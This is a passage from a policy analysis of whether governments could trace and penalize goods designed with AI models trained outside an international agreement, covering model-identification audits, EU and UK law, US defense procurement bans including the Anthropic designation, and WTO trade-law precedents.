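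Invoices are easier to obtain. They show that a manufacturer paid for a model, but not whether its engineers used it for the battery or for something else. Occasionally the token counts on a bill also indicate which model was running. Parikh audited OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many companies running the same open-weight models. Of 96 services, 92 answered like the model they advertised. One sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick answered like Google's Gemma 4, and gave Gemma 4 as its name when asked. For three test messages, it charged for 20, 43 and 24 input tokens, exactly what Gemma 4 uses, whereas Maverick uses 15, 40 and 21.

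The provider replied that it was running Meta's official release, but did not address the token counts. Six days after Parikh reported the problem, OpenRouter no longer listed the service. On the day of the audit, four of ten ordinary requests for Maverick had gone to that provider. A manufacturer who recorded "Llama 4 Maverick" for those requests would have made an incorrect record in good faith. Other sellers may be worse. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines whether shadow APIs, its term for indirect services that resell access to models, provide the models they claim to. Bruckner cites an earlier study in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with Meta's weights.

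A member could also require an AI bill of materials. Software companies already list the components in their programs, and the AI equivalent would list each model with its version, its developer and the models it came from. For the car's battery, the list would have to cover the tools that designers used years earlier, and no one can check it by examining the battery.

The list is in effect an attestation, like the certifications governments already require from contractors. An auditor can test it by interviewing engineers, checking the software on their computers, and comparing the dates of design files with those of the company's subscriptions. This may catch careless companies and those whose employees are willing to talk. Suppliers further back in the supply chain would be harder to reach, as they were for the ozone tax.

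The largest gap in tracing which model was used is open-weight models. When a company runs one on its own computers, the developer does not see the requests, no cloud company bills for them, and only the company running the model can decide whether to keep a log. The website that hosted the file may have recorded the download, but a download does not show that anyone used the model or for which product. Chip purchases do not help either, because the same chips can run models trained inside the agreement. An auditor might find the file on a server, but a company can have a legitimate reason to keep it, such as testing a competitor's product.

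### Composer 2 and Kimi

In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes AI tools for programmers, launched a coding model called Composer 2. VentureBeat reports that the announcement did not mention that Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. Within hours a developer looked at the requests Cursor's software was sending and found an internal model name that included "kimi-k2p5".

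Cursor soon confirmed this. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, acknowledged that it had been a mistake to leave Kimi out of the announcement, and Moonshot said Cursor had used the model under a commercial license through the hosting company Fireworks AI. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company compared possible base models on their knowledge of code, among other things, and chose Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters. It then trained the model further on code and used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training favors the attempts that succeed. Rush also names Kimi in the company's own summary, *A technical report on Composer 2*. Cursor later said that Composer 2.5 started from the same base.

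Nobody broke a trade rule, and the omission lasted only a short time. But if Kimi K2.5 had been an outside-trained model, a carmaker using Composer 2 on launch day would have truthfully listed a model from an American company in its bill of materials. Its managers could have signed the attestation in good faith. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said Kimi accounted for about a quarter of the total computing power used to train Composer 2, so the carmaker's liability would also depend on which derived models the agreement counts.

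A leftover name exposed the connection, and the company then admitted it. Without an admission, the evidence may remain inconclusive. Another company, Writer, sells a model called Palmyra X5 as its own and has not named a base model for it. Parikh found that Palmyra X5 and Qwen3 235B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, are each other's closest match in how they answer. Bruckner had found their answers as similar as two halves of a single model's answers usually are. Parikh concludes only that the models answer alike, because similar answers do not prove that one model derives from the other.

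### A million consignments

Even a good test wrongly flags many consignments when officials apply it to a large volume of trade. Suppose that 1,000,000 consignments arrive in a year and that producers used a particular outside-trained model for 2 percent of them, or 20,000. A test that detects 90 percent of these flags 18,000 and misses 2,000. If it also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 980,000, that adds 9,800. Customs then holds 27,800 consignments, and for about 35 percent of them the producers hadn't used the model.

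The result is very sensitive to the assumptions:

| Share that used the model | Share of those caught | Share of the rest wrongly flagged | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Innocent share of all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 1% | 18,000 | 9,800 | 35% |
| 20% | 90% | 1% | 180,000 | 8,000 | 4% |
| 0.2% | 90% | 1% | 1,800 | 9,980 | 85% |
| 2% | 92.7% | 7.3% | 18,540 | 71,540 | 79% |
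| 2% | 90% | 0.01% | 18,000 | 98 | 0.5% |

If the penalty works and producers abandon the model, the share of consignments that used it might fall from 2 percent to 0.2 percent. Customs would still hold about as many innocent consignments as before, but they would make up 85 percent of those held, so the penalty would look more unfair as it succeeded.

The fourth row uses Bruckner's error rates for checking which model is behind an API, and the last row uses the rate at which Gemini 4 Carbon misclassified human writing as AI-written. The test in the last row detects only whether AI was involved, so it cannot distinguish an outside-trained model from a permitted one, however reassuring its error rate looks. Neither rate comes from tests on traded goods. Nobody can fill in such a table for batteries and tablets, because there is no test whose errors could be measured.

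A second check would help if it failed for different reasons. If it were as accurate as the original test and entirely independent of it, the two together would rightly flag 16,200 consignments and wrongly flag only 98, but the number missed would rise to 3,800. Two detectors that judge writing style would not be independent, as the shared confusion of Kimi K3 with Claude shows. An audit of company records would be closer to independent, but it would be slow, and 27,800 audits a year would need a large staff. Errors would also fall unevenly, since a test that wrongly flags one shipment of a translated book will probably flag every later shipment of it, and one publisher would bear the whole loss.

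### Certifying the training

Once the authority knows the model, it still has to find out whether the developer trained it within the rules. It cannot tell from a model's answers how many FLOP the training took or whether a regulator supervised it, so a certificate of compliant training would have to rest on evidence from the time of training. This evidence would include the license for the run, the data center's records of which chips ran and for how long, the developer's training logs, safety test results, and a list of the models the new one derives from. The regulator could also keep a profile of the model's answers like Parikh's and a cryptographic hash of the finished weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An inspector with access to a model would then only have to check it against its certificate, and could presume that a model without one was outside-trained.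 A fine-tuned copy would no longer match the hash, so it would need either a comparison of weights or its own certificate. For the battery, the exporter could present a valid certificate for a member's model, but the inspector would still have to take the company's word that its engineers had used only that model.

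## Have governments already restricted products because of the AI behind them?

The European Union regulates some foreign AI systems because people in Europe use their output, and it expects developers to follow its copyright rules wherever they train their models. An English court has ruled on whether importing a model trained abroad can infringe copyright. American law bars defense contractors from using models made by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and in 2026 the Pentagon ordered its contractors to stop using models made by Anthropic, an American developer. None of these measures is based on an international agreement about training, and none would clearly stop the car at the border because an AI model proposed its battery's chemistry.

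### Output that reaches Europe

The EU's AI Act, which has applied in stages since February 2025, covers companies that sell or use AI systems in Europe. Article 2(1)(c) extends it to providers and professional users in other countries "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". According to the Act's preamble, this clause is meant to stop European companies from avoiding the Act by sending work abroad. For example, a bank in Paris could have a foreign contractor score loan applications with an AI system and then act on the scores. The clause brings the contractor under the Act even though the system would never enter Europe.

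The Act defines "output" to include predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. The model's proposed battery chemistry is an output, but the battery itself probably is not, and the carmaker used the proposal in its own factory abroad. Even if a court read the clause more broadly, the car could still enter Europe, because most of the Act's duties concern listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and battery design is not one of them. The recital is also narrower than the article, since it refers to output "intended" for use in the Union. Recitals are not binding on their own, but judges use them to interpret the law, and this one could protect a foreign firm that did not know its work would end up in Europe.

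Recital 106 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to a rule about models trained outside an agreement. Article 53, which is binding, requires anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including honoring copyright owners' opt-outs from data mining. This duty applies even if the model's weights are published. Recital 106 adds that it applies wherever the copying for training took place, so that no developer gains an advantage in Europe by following looser rules elsewhere. Members of an AI agreement could give the same reason for penalizing models trained under looser safety rules. But Article 53 requires only a policy, and copyright lawyers disagree about whether a recital can extend EU copyright law to copying done outside the EU.

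The duty falls only on the developer, and only if it offers the model in Europe. If the carmaker uses a model that nobody offers there, neither company has any duties under Article 53. A developer might still have to comply if it designed batteries with its own unreleased model and sold them in Europe. Recital 97 exempts a model that its developer uses purely internally, provided that this use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. However, the possible duty for the battery developer is only an inference from one sentence in a recital.

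Enforcement has hardly begun. The duties for general-purpose models started in August 2025, but the European Commission has been able to fine their providers only since August 2, 2026. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also ask providers to withdraw a model, and can fine those that refuse. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The main duties for high-risk systems, on which Article 2(1)(c) largely depends, were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 or later. It is too soon to judge how either rule works against an unwilling foreign firm.

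### A model trained abroad and downloaded in Britain

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, for training on its photographs without permission. British copyright law covers only copying that takes place in Britain. Getty dropped the training claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training had taken place there.

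Getty's remaining claim was about importing. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a company infringes copyright if it imports an "infringing copy" for business and knows, or has reason to believe, that it is one. An article made abroad counts as an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion's weights were an infringing copy because training the model in Britain would have meant copying Getty's photographs.

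In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, decided by the English High Court in November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted half of this argument. She held that an article can be intangible, so a file of weights may qualify, but that an infringing copy must contain the work or have contained it at some point. An earlier case had treated a memory chip as an infringing copy while it briefly held a pirated video game. Training had adjusted Stable Diffusion's weights in response to the photographs, but Smith found that the weights had never stored them, so it was not enough that making the model involved copying.

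A week later a Munich court took a different view of OpenAI's models, holding in *GEMA v OpenAI* that they had memorized song lyrics and therefore contained copies of them. In December 2025 Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", so higher courts may revise her reading. Both courts looked at what the weights contain, which would not help members of an AI agreement, because a model's weights don't record whether a regulator licensed the training run.

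Members could still borrow the British rule's hypothetical test of whether making the article in Britain would have been lawful. A law could define an outside-trained model as one whose training would have broken the rules if done in a member country, and ban its import whatever the weights contain. The ban would cover the household robot that runs such a model, but not the car, which contains neither the model nor copies of its training data.

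### DeepSeek and the defense contractor

American procurement law restricts the use of certain AI models as well as their sale. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, reproduced in AGORA, gave the Pentagon 30 days to require the removal of AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent, High Flyer, from its systems. From that deadline, contractors may not use that AI "with respect to the performance of a contract" with the department. The ban also covers AI from any company that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least a 20 percent stake.

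A contractor therefore breaks the rule if its engineers ask a DeepSeek model to design a bracket for a fighter jet, even though the jet contains only metal. Of these measures, this one comes closest to the wide reading of an output penalty. But it bans use of the model only for the contract and only while the contractor is performing it. If the carmaker designed its battery with DeepSeek's model last year and sells the Pentagon an ordinary car this year, the section does not prevent the sale.

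Other foreign developers face a weaker rule. Section 1532 of the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act only told the secretary of defense to "consider" guidance excluding AI from companies based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or on certain government lists, if the secretary found that the AI posed a security risk. Contractors have to stop using that AI only if the secretary issues the guidance. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes the section more strongly, as prohibiting the Pentagon from using AI from those four countries.

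The statutory ban has no certificate, inspection or test of its own. Freshfields tells contractors that they will have to investigate the origins and ownership of the AI they use, and compares the ban to the 2019 one on Huawei telecommunications equipment. It is harder to tell whether a ban covers a copied model than whether it covers a router. The statute covers "successor" AI only if DeepSeek or a High Flyer company developed it, so it is unclear whether a DeepSeek model that an American company has fine-tuned still counts. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi, a model from Moonshot, which is Chinese but has no stated link to High Flyer. Whether the ban covers Composer 2 would therefore depend on whether the secretary had issued guidance about Moonshot.

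The secretary can waive the ban case by case for research, testing, military operations and "mission critical functions". The last category could cover almost any model that a contractor found hard to replace.

### The order to stop using Claude

The US military began using Anthropic's AI model Claude in 2024, under contract terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. About an hour later Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

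The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code covers national security systems, such as those that control weapons. Section 4713 of Title 41 covers an agency's information technology more generally. The government had never before designated an American company in this way.

Officials differed on what contractors had to stop doing. Hegseth's announcement covered all business with Anthropic, even for a contractor's work for a supermarket. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered contractors to stop using Anthropic products on defense work within 180 days. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that only Davies could grant exemptions, for critical operations with no viable alternative. Anthropic maintained that the section 3252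 designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

The government's lawyers described the section 3252 designation even more narrowly. According to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026), they told the court that it would apply to a project only if Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on it. They said a contractor could even use Claude, under an ordinary license, to write software for a national security system, and that the Pentagon would need some other authority to forbid this. The lawyers distinguished an input to the delivered product from a tool used to design it, much as the patent court did in *Bayer*, and an output penalty would have to cover such tools.

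### Asking everyone who might know

The Pentagon relied on its contractors to report where they used Claude. In a memo of July 9, the Air Force Research Laboratory told contractors to search their systems for Anthropic products, report any they found by August 1 and remove them by September 1. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that companies submitted their answers through an online form. Many had trouble answering because software firms build on one another's products, and a program may send requests to Claude without its user knowing.

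Anthropic could not have supplied the answers for the military's own systems, because the company could no longer see the requests people sent to Claude once a contractor or the Pentagon had installed it there.

Mayer Brown's *DoW’s Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026) describes different offices of the same agency sending contractors different certificates, with different deadlines and scopes. Some had one box for companies that used Anthropic products and another for companies that did not, and at least one was so badly worded that a contractor could arguably have checked either. Large contractors wrote their own versions for their suppliers. One of these required a supplier either to certify that a comprehensive audit of its systems and vendors had found no Anthropic products or to attach a plan for removing them by a fixed date.

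The longer questionnaires asked whether Anthropic's technology was used in anything the company delivered, whether any vendor further down its supply chain used it, and whether the company planned to adopt it in future. Many cited the False Statements Act, which makes it a crime to lie to the federal government. Mayer Brown advised contractors to certify only what they had checked, since some requests asked for more than the contracts allowed.

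Procurement rules contain a more orderly procedure, which starts when the government issues a formal exclusion order under the law that includes section 4713. A contractor whose contract has the relevant clause must then report any use of the product within three business days and explain within ten how it will correct the problem. According to an earlier alert by Mayer Brown (2026), these duties extend to subcontractors at every level. Wiley reported that, as of early April, the government had issued no such order against Anthropic. By July, Mayer Brown thought the designation alone might trigger similar duties.

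Trade associations told the court in California that their members faced "a compliance crisis" because they had no clear guidance on what to do when "Anthropic-assisted work product" was already part of what they sold. A company can cancel its Claude subscription in a day, but the code Claude wrote for it last year remains in the product, and removing that code may mean rewriting the program. The orders to remove Anthropic products did not settle whether companies also had to remove such code.

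Some companies stopped using Claude to avoid the uncertainty, even where nobody had clearly told them to. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with defense. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it. Anthropic feared that the measures, if they took full effect, would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Anthropic made these forecasts as a litigant, and an injunction in March suspended much of what they assumed. But the early reactions suggest that a vague rule with severe penalties can drive firms away from a model faster than a precise rule can, while also penalizing uses that the vague rule never covered.

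### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, which reached opposite conclusions. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (August 27, 2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the Pentagon had misapplied section 3252. That section concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and a vendor that openly insists on its contract terms is doing neither. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order to cut all commercial ties.

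The other designation remained in force after Lin's ruling. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports that the Pentagon official Emil Michael said Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk for the department and its industrial base. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under section 4713 by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). That section refers to "any person" who may manipulate a system, and the majority held that the person need not intend harm. Restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and the Pentagon could reasonably worry that this would happen again. On the free-speech claim, the majority concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's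 opinions about AI regulation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had deception and subversion in mind. The industry association CCIA agrees with her. In CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), Burke Kappler warns that a vendor can now be treated as a security risk for openly enforcing ordinary license terms. Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought in late November that the court probably would.

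Neither statute would support an output penalty, even on the majority's reading, because both protect the government's own systems from what a supplier might do to them. Once the Pentagon buys the car, the model that proposed its battery chemistry can't refuse a request or change how the car behaves. Members of an AI agreement would therefore need new laws that penalize the use of an outside-trained model whether or not the finished product is dangerous. The concession about Hegseth's order suggests that such a law would also need explicit language to cover a company's unrelated business.

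### Names, training methods and the duty to know

| Measure | What triggers it | Who has to know about the model | Would it cover the car's battery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU output clause | Use of the output in Europe | The system's foreign provider or user | Probably not |
| EU copyright duty | Sale of a model in Europe, and how its developer handles copyright | The developer | No |
| British import rule in *Getty* | A copy of a protected work inside the model | The importer, and the copyright owner who sues | No |
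| DeepSeek ban | The model's maker | The contractor | Only if designed for a defense contract |
| Anthropic designation | The model's maker | The contractor and its suppliers | Officials disagreed about such uses |

The two American measures reach furthest into a company's work because they require the least information about the model. A contractor needs only a name, and can start by searching its invoices for it. The European copyright duty and Getty's lawsuit concerned how models were trained, but they placed the burden on the developer or on someone suing it, who could at least argue about the developer's own records. An output penalty would hold a manufacturer responsible for how somebody else trained a model, which none of these measures does.

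Members could spare manufacturers that task by judging the training themselves and publishing a list of models trained outside the agreement. The penalty would then identify models by name, as the DeepSeek ban does, and would be similarly hard to apply to renamed copies.

Even with a list, customs officers would have less power over foreign manufacturers than the Pentagon has over its suppliers. Defense contractors depend on the government's money and have signed contracts that let it demand information, and an American executive can go to prison for giving a false answer. A carmaker in a non-member country has no contract with the customs authority, and its own government may refuse to prosecute anyone who lies to that authority. The authority could make the importer sign one instead, but the importer knows less about the carmaker's design office than the carmaker does. Trade rules also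 give governments more freedom to choose what they buy for themselves than to restrict what private buyers import.

The Pentagon itself wavered, moving its deadline from late August to early September and then to September 29. Meanwhile, White House officials were discussing cooperation on Mythos, Anthropic's newest model, and the press reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it. Governments that had agreed to penalize a model trained outside their agreement would be tempted to use it too if it were better than anything their own developers could offer. They would also have to agree on a single certificate for exporters to sign, which the Pentagon did not manage within one department.

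## Would world trade law allow the penalty on goods?

A government that blocks imported goods may have to defend itself at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Nearly every large trading country belongs to the WTO, including the United States, China and Russia, so a country that stayed outside an AI agreement would probably still have WTO rights against the agreement's members. For goods, those rights come mainly from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty that became part of WTO law in 1995.

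A ban on the car with the AI-designed battery could violate three GATT articles. Article I requires a WTO member to treat goods from every other WTO member as well as it treats like goods from anywhere else. Article III requires it to apply its internal taxes and regulations no less favorably to imports than to like domestic goods. Article XI prohibits nearly all import bans and quotas. The ban could avoid Article XI under a note to Article III. If a country applies the same rule to domestic and imported goods, Article III governs the rule instead, even if the country enforces it on imports at the border. Countries imposing the ban would therefore have good reason to stop their own carmakers from using outside-trained models too.

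Charging a special duty on the car would not avoid the problem, because Article II forbids WTO members to charge more than the maximum rates they have notified (Garg 2026, *The EU CBAM is taken to the WTO*).

A separate treaty, the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, covers mandatory rules about a product's characteristics "or their related processes and production methods". Lawyers disagree about whether "related" includes a production method that leaves no trace in the product. If it does, the ban would have to treat like products equally under this agreement as well, and could restrict trade no more than necessary for a legitimate objective such as safety or national security.

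### When are two cars "like"?

The Appellate Body, the WTO's highest tribunal, has judged how closely two products compete by comparing their physical properties, end uses, tariff classification and appeal to consumers (Porterfield 2019, *Border Adjustments for Carbon Taxes, PPMs, and the WTO*).

Suppose two electric cars have the same range and price, but an outside-trained model designed the battery in one of them. The cars are physically the same for practical purposes, people use them in the same way, and they fall under the same tariff code. Only consumers' tastes could make them unlike. If most buyers refused to own a car whose battery was designed by such a model, the two cars would hardly compete, and a panel might find them unlike. Porterfield accepts this in theory but thinks a difference in a production method that leaves no trace in the product is generally not enough. Buyers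 would also have to know which model designed the battery, which they cannot learn by inspecting the car.

Physical differences between products matter in trade law, as a dispute over asbestos shows. France had banned asbestos, and Canada argued that the ban discriminated against its fibers in favor of safer substitutes. In 2001 the Appellate Body held that Canada had not proved that the fibers and the substitutes were "like" products, in part because asbestos causes cancer. Similar reasoning could support a penalty on the household robot that runs an outside-trained model, since the model is inside the robot and may affect how safely it behaves. The reasoning would be harder to apply to the car's battery, which is no more dangerous for having come from that model.

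### Chemicals, tuna and shrimp

An early ruling on production inputs, *US–Superfund* (1987), concerned a tax. In 1986 Congress taxed certain chemicals to pay for cleaning up toxic waste, and also taxed imported substances made from those chemicals. Congress later revived this tax, with effect from July 2022. Canada and the European Economic Community objected that any pollution from making the imports had occurred outside the United States. The panel upheld the import tax to the extent that it matched the burden on like domestic substances. According to Porterfield, the panel considered it irrelevant whether the tax was meant to raise revenue or protect the environment.

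Import bans did much worse. In the eastern Pacific, tuna often swim beneath dolphins, and fishing crews can drown the dolphins by setting nets around them. The United States banned tuna from countries without a dolphin protection program comparable to its own. Mexico complained, and in 1991 a panel ruled that the ban broke Article XI. The panel reasoned that rules about fishing methods "could not possibly affect tuna as a product", so the note to Article III did not apply. It also refused to apply GATT's exceptions for animal life and natural resources, because any country could then dictate conservation policy to countries that wanted to sell to it.

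In 1994, a second panel, which heard a complaint from the European Economic Community and the Netherlands, also ruled against the ban, for a partly different reason. It accepted that a country could protect natural resources outside its territory, but objected that the ban was designed to force other governments to change their policies. Neither tuna report became binding, because adoption under the old GATT system required consensus, so the losing country could block it.

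The Appellate Body rejected the second panel's reasoning in *US–Shrimp* (1998), usually called Shrimp–Turtle. The United States had banned shrimp from countries that did not require turtle excluder devices, which let sea turtles escape trawling nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. The Appellate Body held that a country can sometimes make access to its market depend on another country's policies, and that turtles are an exhaustible natural resource. It also noted that the turtle species migrate through American waters.

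But the United States lost because of the way it applied the ban. It required other governments to adopt essentially its own program, and it turned away shrimp caught with the devices if they came from an uncertified country. It negotiated seriously with countries in the Americas but not with the complainants. Some Caribbean and western Atlantic countries had three years to adapt, while other countries had about four months. Officials also gave rejected countries no formal hearing or written reasons.

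The United States kept the ban but began to accept comparably effective programs and opened talks with countries around the Indian Ocean. When Malaysia complained again, the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban in 2001. The United States had to negotiate in good faith but did not have to reach an agreement first. Porterfield draws two questions from the shrimp rulings: whether access depends on what governments do or on what private producers do, and whether the importing country demands a particular method or only a certain standard of protection.

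### Labels, seals and palm oil

Mexico later challenged the American "dolphin-safe" label in *US–Tuna II*. Mexican companies could sell tuna without the label, but large retailers did not want unlabeled tuna. In 2012 the Appellate Body held that the labeling rules were a technical regulation and that they discriminated against Mexico, because they were strict about the Mexican fleet's fishing method but lax about other methods that killed dolphins in other oceans. The United States changed its rules twice before it won in December 2018, ten years after Mexico first complained, but it never had to stop distinguishing between tuna products by how the tuna was caught.

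*EC–Seal Products* (2014) concerned a European Union ban on seal products that responded to public disgust at cruel hunting. The EU exempted products from traditional Inuit hunts, and in practice this exemption benefited Greenland much more than Canada or Norway. The Appellate Body found that the ban was necessary to protect public morals, another of GATT's exceptions, but that the EU had designed and applied the Inuit exemption unfairly. The EU then narrowed its exemptions and kept the ban.

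In the seal ruling, the Appellate Body also did not decide whether the ban set out a "related" production method, so the reach of the agreement on technical barriers remains unclear. It did hold that a rule can break Articles I and III of GATT just by worsening the market prospects of one country's goods compared with like goods. A government can justify that harm only through GATT's exceptions. A ban on products of outside-trained models would mostly affect countries where such models are common, so it would probably need an exception even if members applied the same rule to their own firms.

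The palm oil cases concerned the EU's decision to stop counting biofuel made from palm oil toward its renewable energy targets by 2030, because rising demand pushes farming into forests and peatland. In separate cases brought by Malaysia (2024) and Indonesia (2025), panels accepted that the EU could act on emissions from land clearing abroad, but faulted the EU for relying on data it had not reviewed in time and for problems with its exemption for low-risk palm oil. In April 2026 the EU told the WTO that it had changed its rules to comply and objected to Indonesia's request to retaliate.

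The next test is the EU's carbon border charge, which also depends on how a factory abroad made the goods. Russia challenged the charge at the WTO in May 2025. Squire Patton Boggs' *Russia Brings WTO Claims Against CBAM and Other Countries Express Serious Concerns* lists the parts it disputes, which include the method for calculating emissions, the default values and the verification requirements. An authority charging for AI use would need its own version of each. The EU replied in July 2026 that the charge is an even-handed environmental measure, and opposed the creation of a panel. Ziegler's *Panel to review EU carbon border adjustment mechanism and emissions trading scheme* (2026) reports that WTO members agreed on September 25 to create one. The panel's ruling could affect the legal prospects of an AI charge more than any earlier case, because it may show how far an authority can rely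 on assumed figures when a foreign producer doesn't supply real ones.

### Two readings of the same treaty

Trade lawyers disagree about whether GATT contains a general rule against penalizing goods for production methods that leave no trace in the product. Those who think it does see such penalties as a way for countries with large markets to govern everyone else. Mexican voters had no say in American dolphin policy, but their fishing industry bore its cost. If a country can reject tuna because of the nets, it might also reject shirts because of the wages or steel because of the exporting country's tax rates, and the market access that governments bargained for would be worth much less. The trade lawyer Warren Maruyama, quoted by Porterfield, wrote in 2011 that no panel or Appellate Body ruling had allowed restrictions on like products because of foreign production methods that left no trace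 in them. His claim fits the tuna reports well, but it is hard to reconcile with the 2001 shrimp ruling unless it excludes restrictions allowed under GATT's exceptions.

Other lawyers point out that the treaty contains no such rule. Article III refers to like products and to laws that affect their sale, and does not exclude laws about how they are made. Porterfield cites Robert Howse and Donald Regan, who in 2000 called the distinction between products and processes illusory. They argue that a country does not discriminate by origin if it applies the same process rule to its own producers. They also argue that it is only deciding what may enter its own market, since foreign producers can still use the method and sell elsewhere.

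Both sides can cite Article XX(e), which allows restrictions on products of prison labor. It shows that GATT's drafters knew about trade measures based on production methods. But if such measures were generally lawful, the drafters would have had less reason to write an exception for one of them.

The first camp would have good reason to object to an output penalty, because its purpose is to change how other governments regulate AI. The second camp has a good reply where the danger crosses borders. A model trained carelessly in one country could help someone build a biological weapon for use in another, so members would have a more direct interest in foreign training than in foreign wages. The shrimp rulings support the second camp on this point if members can prove the danger and apply the penalty fairly.

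### The health exception

Trager and colleagues rely mainly on Article XX(b), which permits measures "necessary" to protect human, animal or plant life or health. This test is harder to meet than the one for the natural resources exception, which allowed the shrimp ban and only requires a measure to "relate" to conservation. An AI ban could hardly qualify for the natural resources exception. Members could also invoke the public morals exception, as the EU did for its seal ban, but the Appellate Body applies a necessity test there too.

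According to Trager and colleagues, a panel would weigh the importance of the interest, how much the measure helps protect it, how much the measure restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

They think it is safe to assume that the interest is important enough, given the risks from AI. If a complainant argued that the risk of catastrophe is speculative, members would not have to prove that most experts agreed with them. The Appellate Body held in the asbestos case that a government may in good faith rely on the views of a minority of qualified scientists.

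It would be much harder to show how banning the car contributes to safety. The ban helps only if lost exports persuade the non-member's government or companies to change how they train AI, because the car itself is not the danger. In *Brazil–Retreaded Tyres* (2007), the Appellate Body accepted that a measure might take years to have a visible effect, and that a government could rely on reasoning as well as statistics. But the measure still had to be capable of making a material contribution. The traceability problem would also weaken the legal case, because a complainant could argue that customs officers can't tell which cars the ban covers. The complainant could quote the Montreal Protocol's own experts, who concluded in 1993 that identifying goods made with ozone-depleting substances was mostly infeasible.

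A ban restricts trade more than any other available measure, which makes it harder to justify. Limiting it to products for which the model was essential would restrict trade less, but members would also have to prove that the model was essential.

A complainant would also propose milder alternatives, such as barring the model itself, inspecting robots for dangerous software or denying chips to the non-member. Denying chips is an export restriction, which Article XI also covers, but it affects far fewer goods than the ban and acts directly on training. Members could reply that they already take all these measures and need the ban as well. That argument worked for Brazil, because the Appellate Body recognized that one part of a broad policy may not be able to replace another.

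The members' stated reasons for the penalty would also matter. McLure (2011), in *The GATT-Legality of Border Adjustments for Carbon Taxes*, notes that American drafters of a climate bill referred many times to carbon leakage, the movement of emissions to countries with weaker rules, but never to American competitiveness. Preventing leakage might justify an exception under Article XX, but protecting competitiveness would not. If a minister promised that an AI ban would protect local software companies, the complainant could use that promise as evidence against the ban.

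### The opening clause

A measure that passes the necessity test must also satisfy the opening words of Article XX. These forbid arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail, as well as disguised restrictions on trade. The United States lost at this stage in 1998 and the EU in 2014, although the Appellate Body had accepted their aims.

The International AI Organization that Trager and colleagues propose would certify countries, so members might turn away a car from an uncertified country even if its maker used only models trained under the agreement. That would repeat the mistake the United States made when it rejected shrimp caught with the right equipment because the exporting country had no certificate. Members would need to let such a carmaker prove that it used only those models, even though a company cannot easily prove that it has never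 used a particular model. A country whose own AI rules are comparably effective should also qualify without copying the members' laws.

Exemptions would be just as risky. Members might want to exempt a valuable cancer drug, a military ally or models that their own companies had trained before the agreement. Each exemption would need a reason connected to AI safety. Brazil lost the tire case partly because it had exempted its partners in a South American trade bloc for a reason unrelated to the health risks of discarded tires. An exemption for the cancer drug might be defensible, since the ban is meant to protect life, but one for an ally would not be.

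Finally, members would have to negotiate seriously with the non-member before excluding its goods, explain their decisions in writing and give exporters a way to challenge them. These steps would be fairly easy. Treating members' own companies equally would be harder, because any of them might have used an open-weight model trained outside the agreement.

### "Prima facie" lawful?

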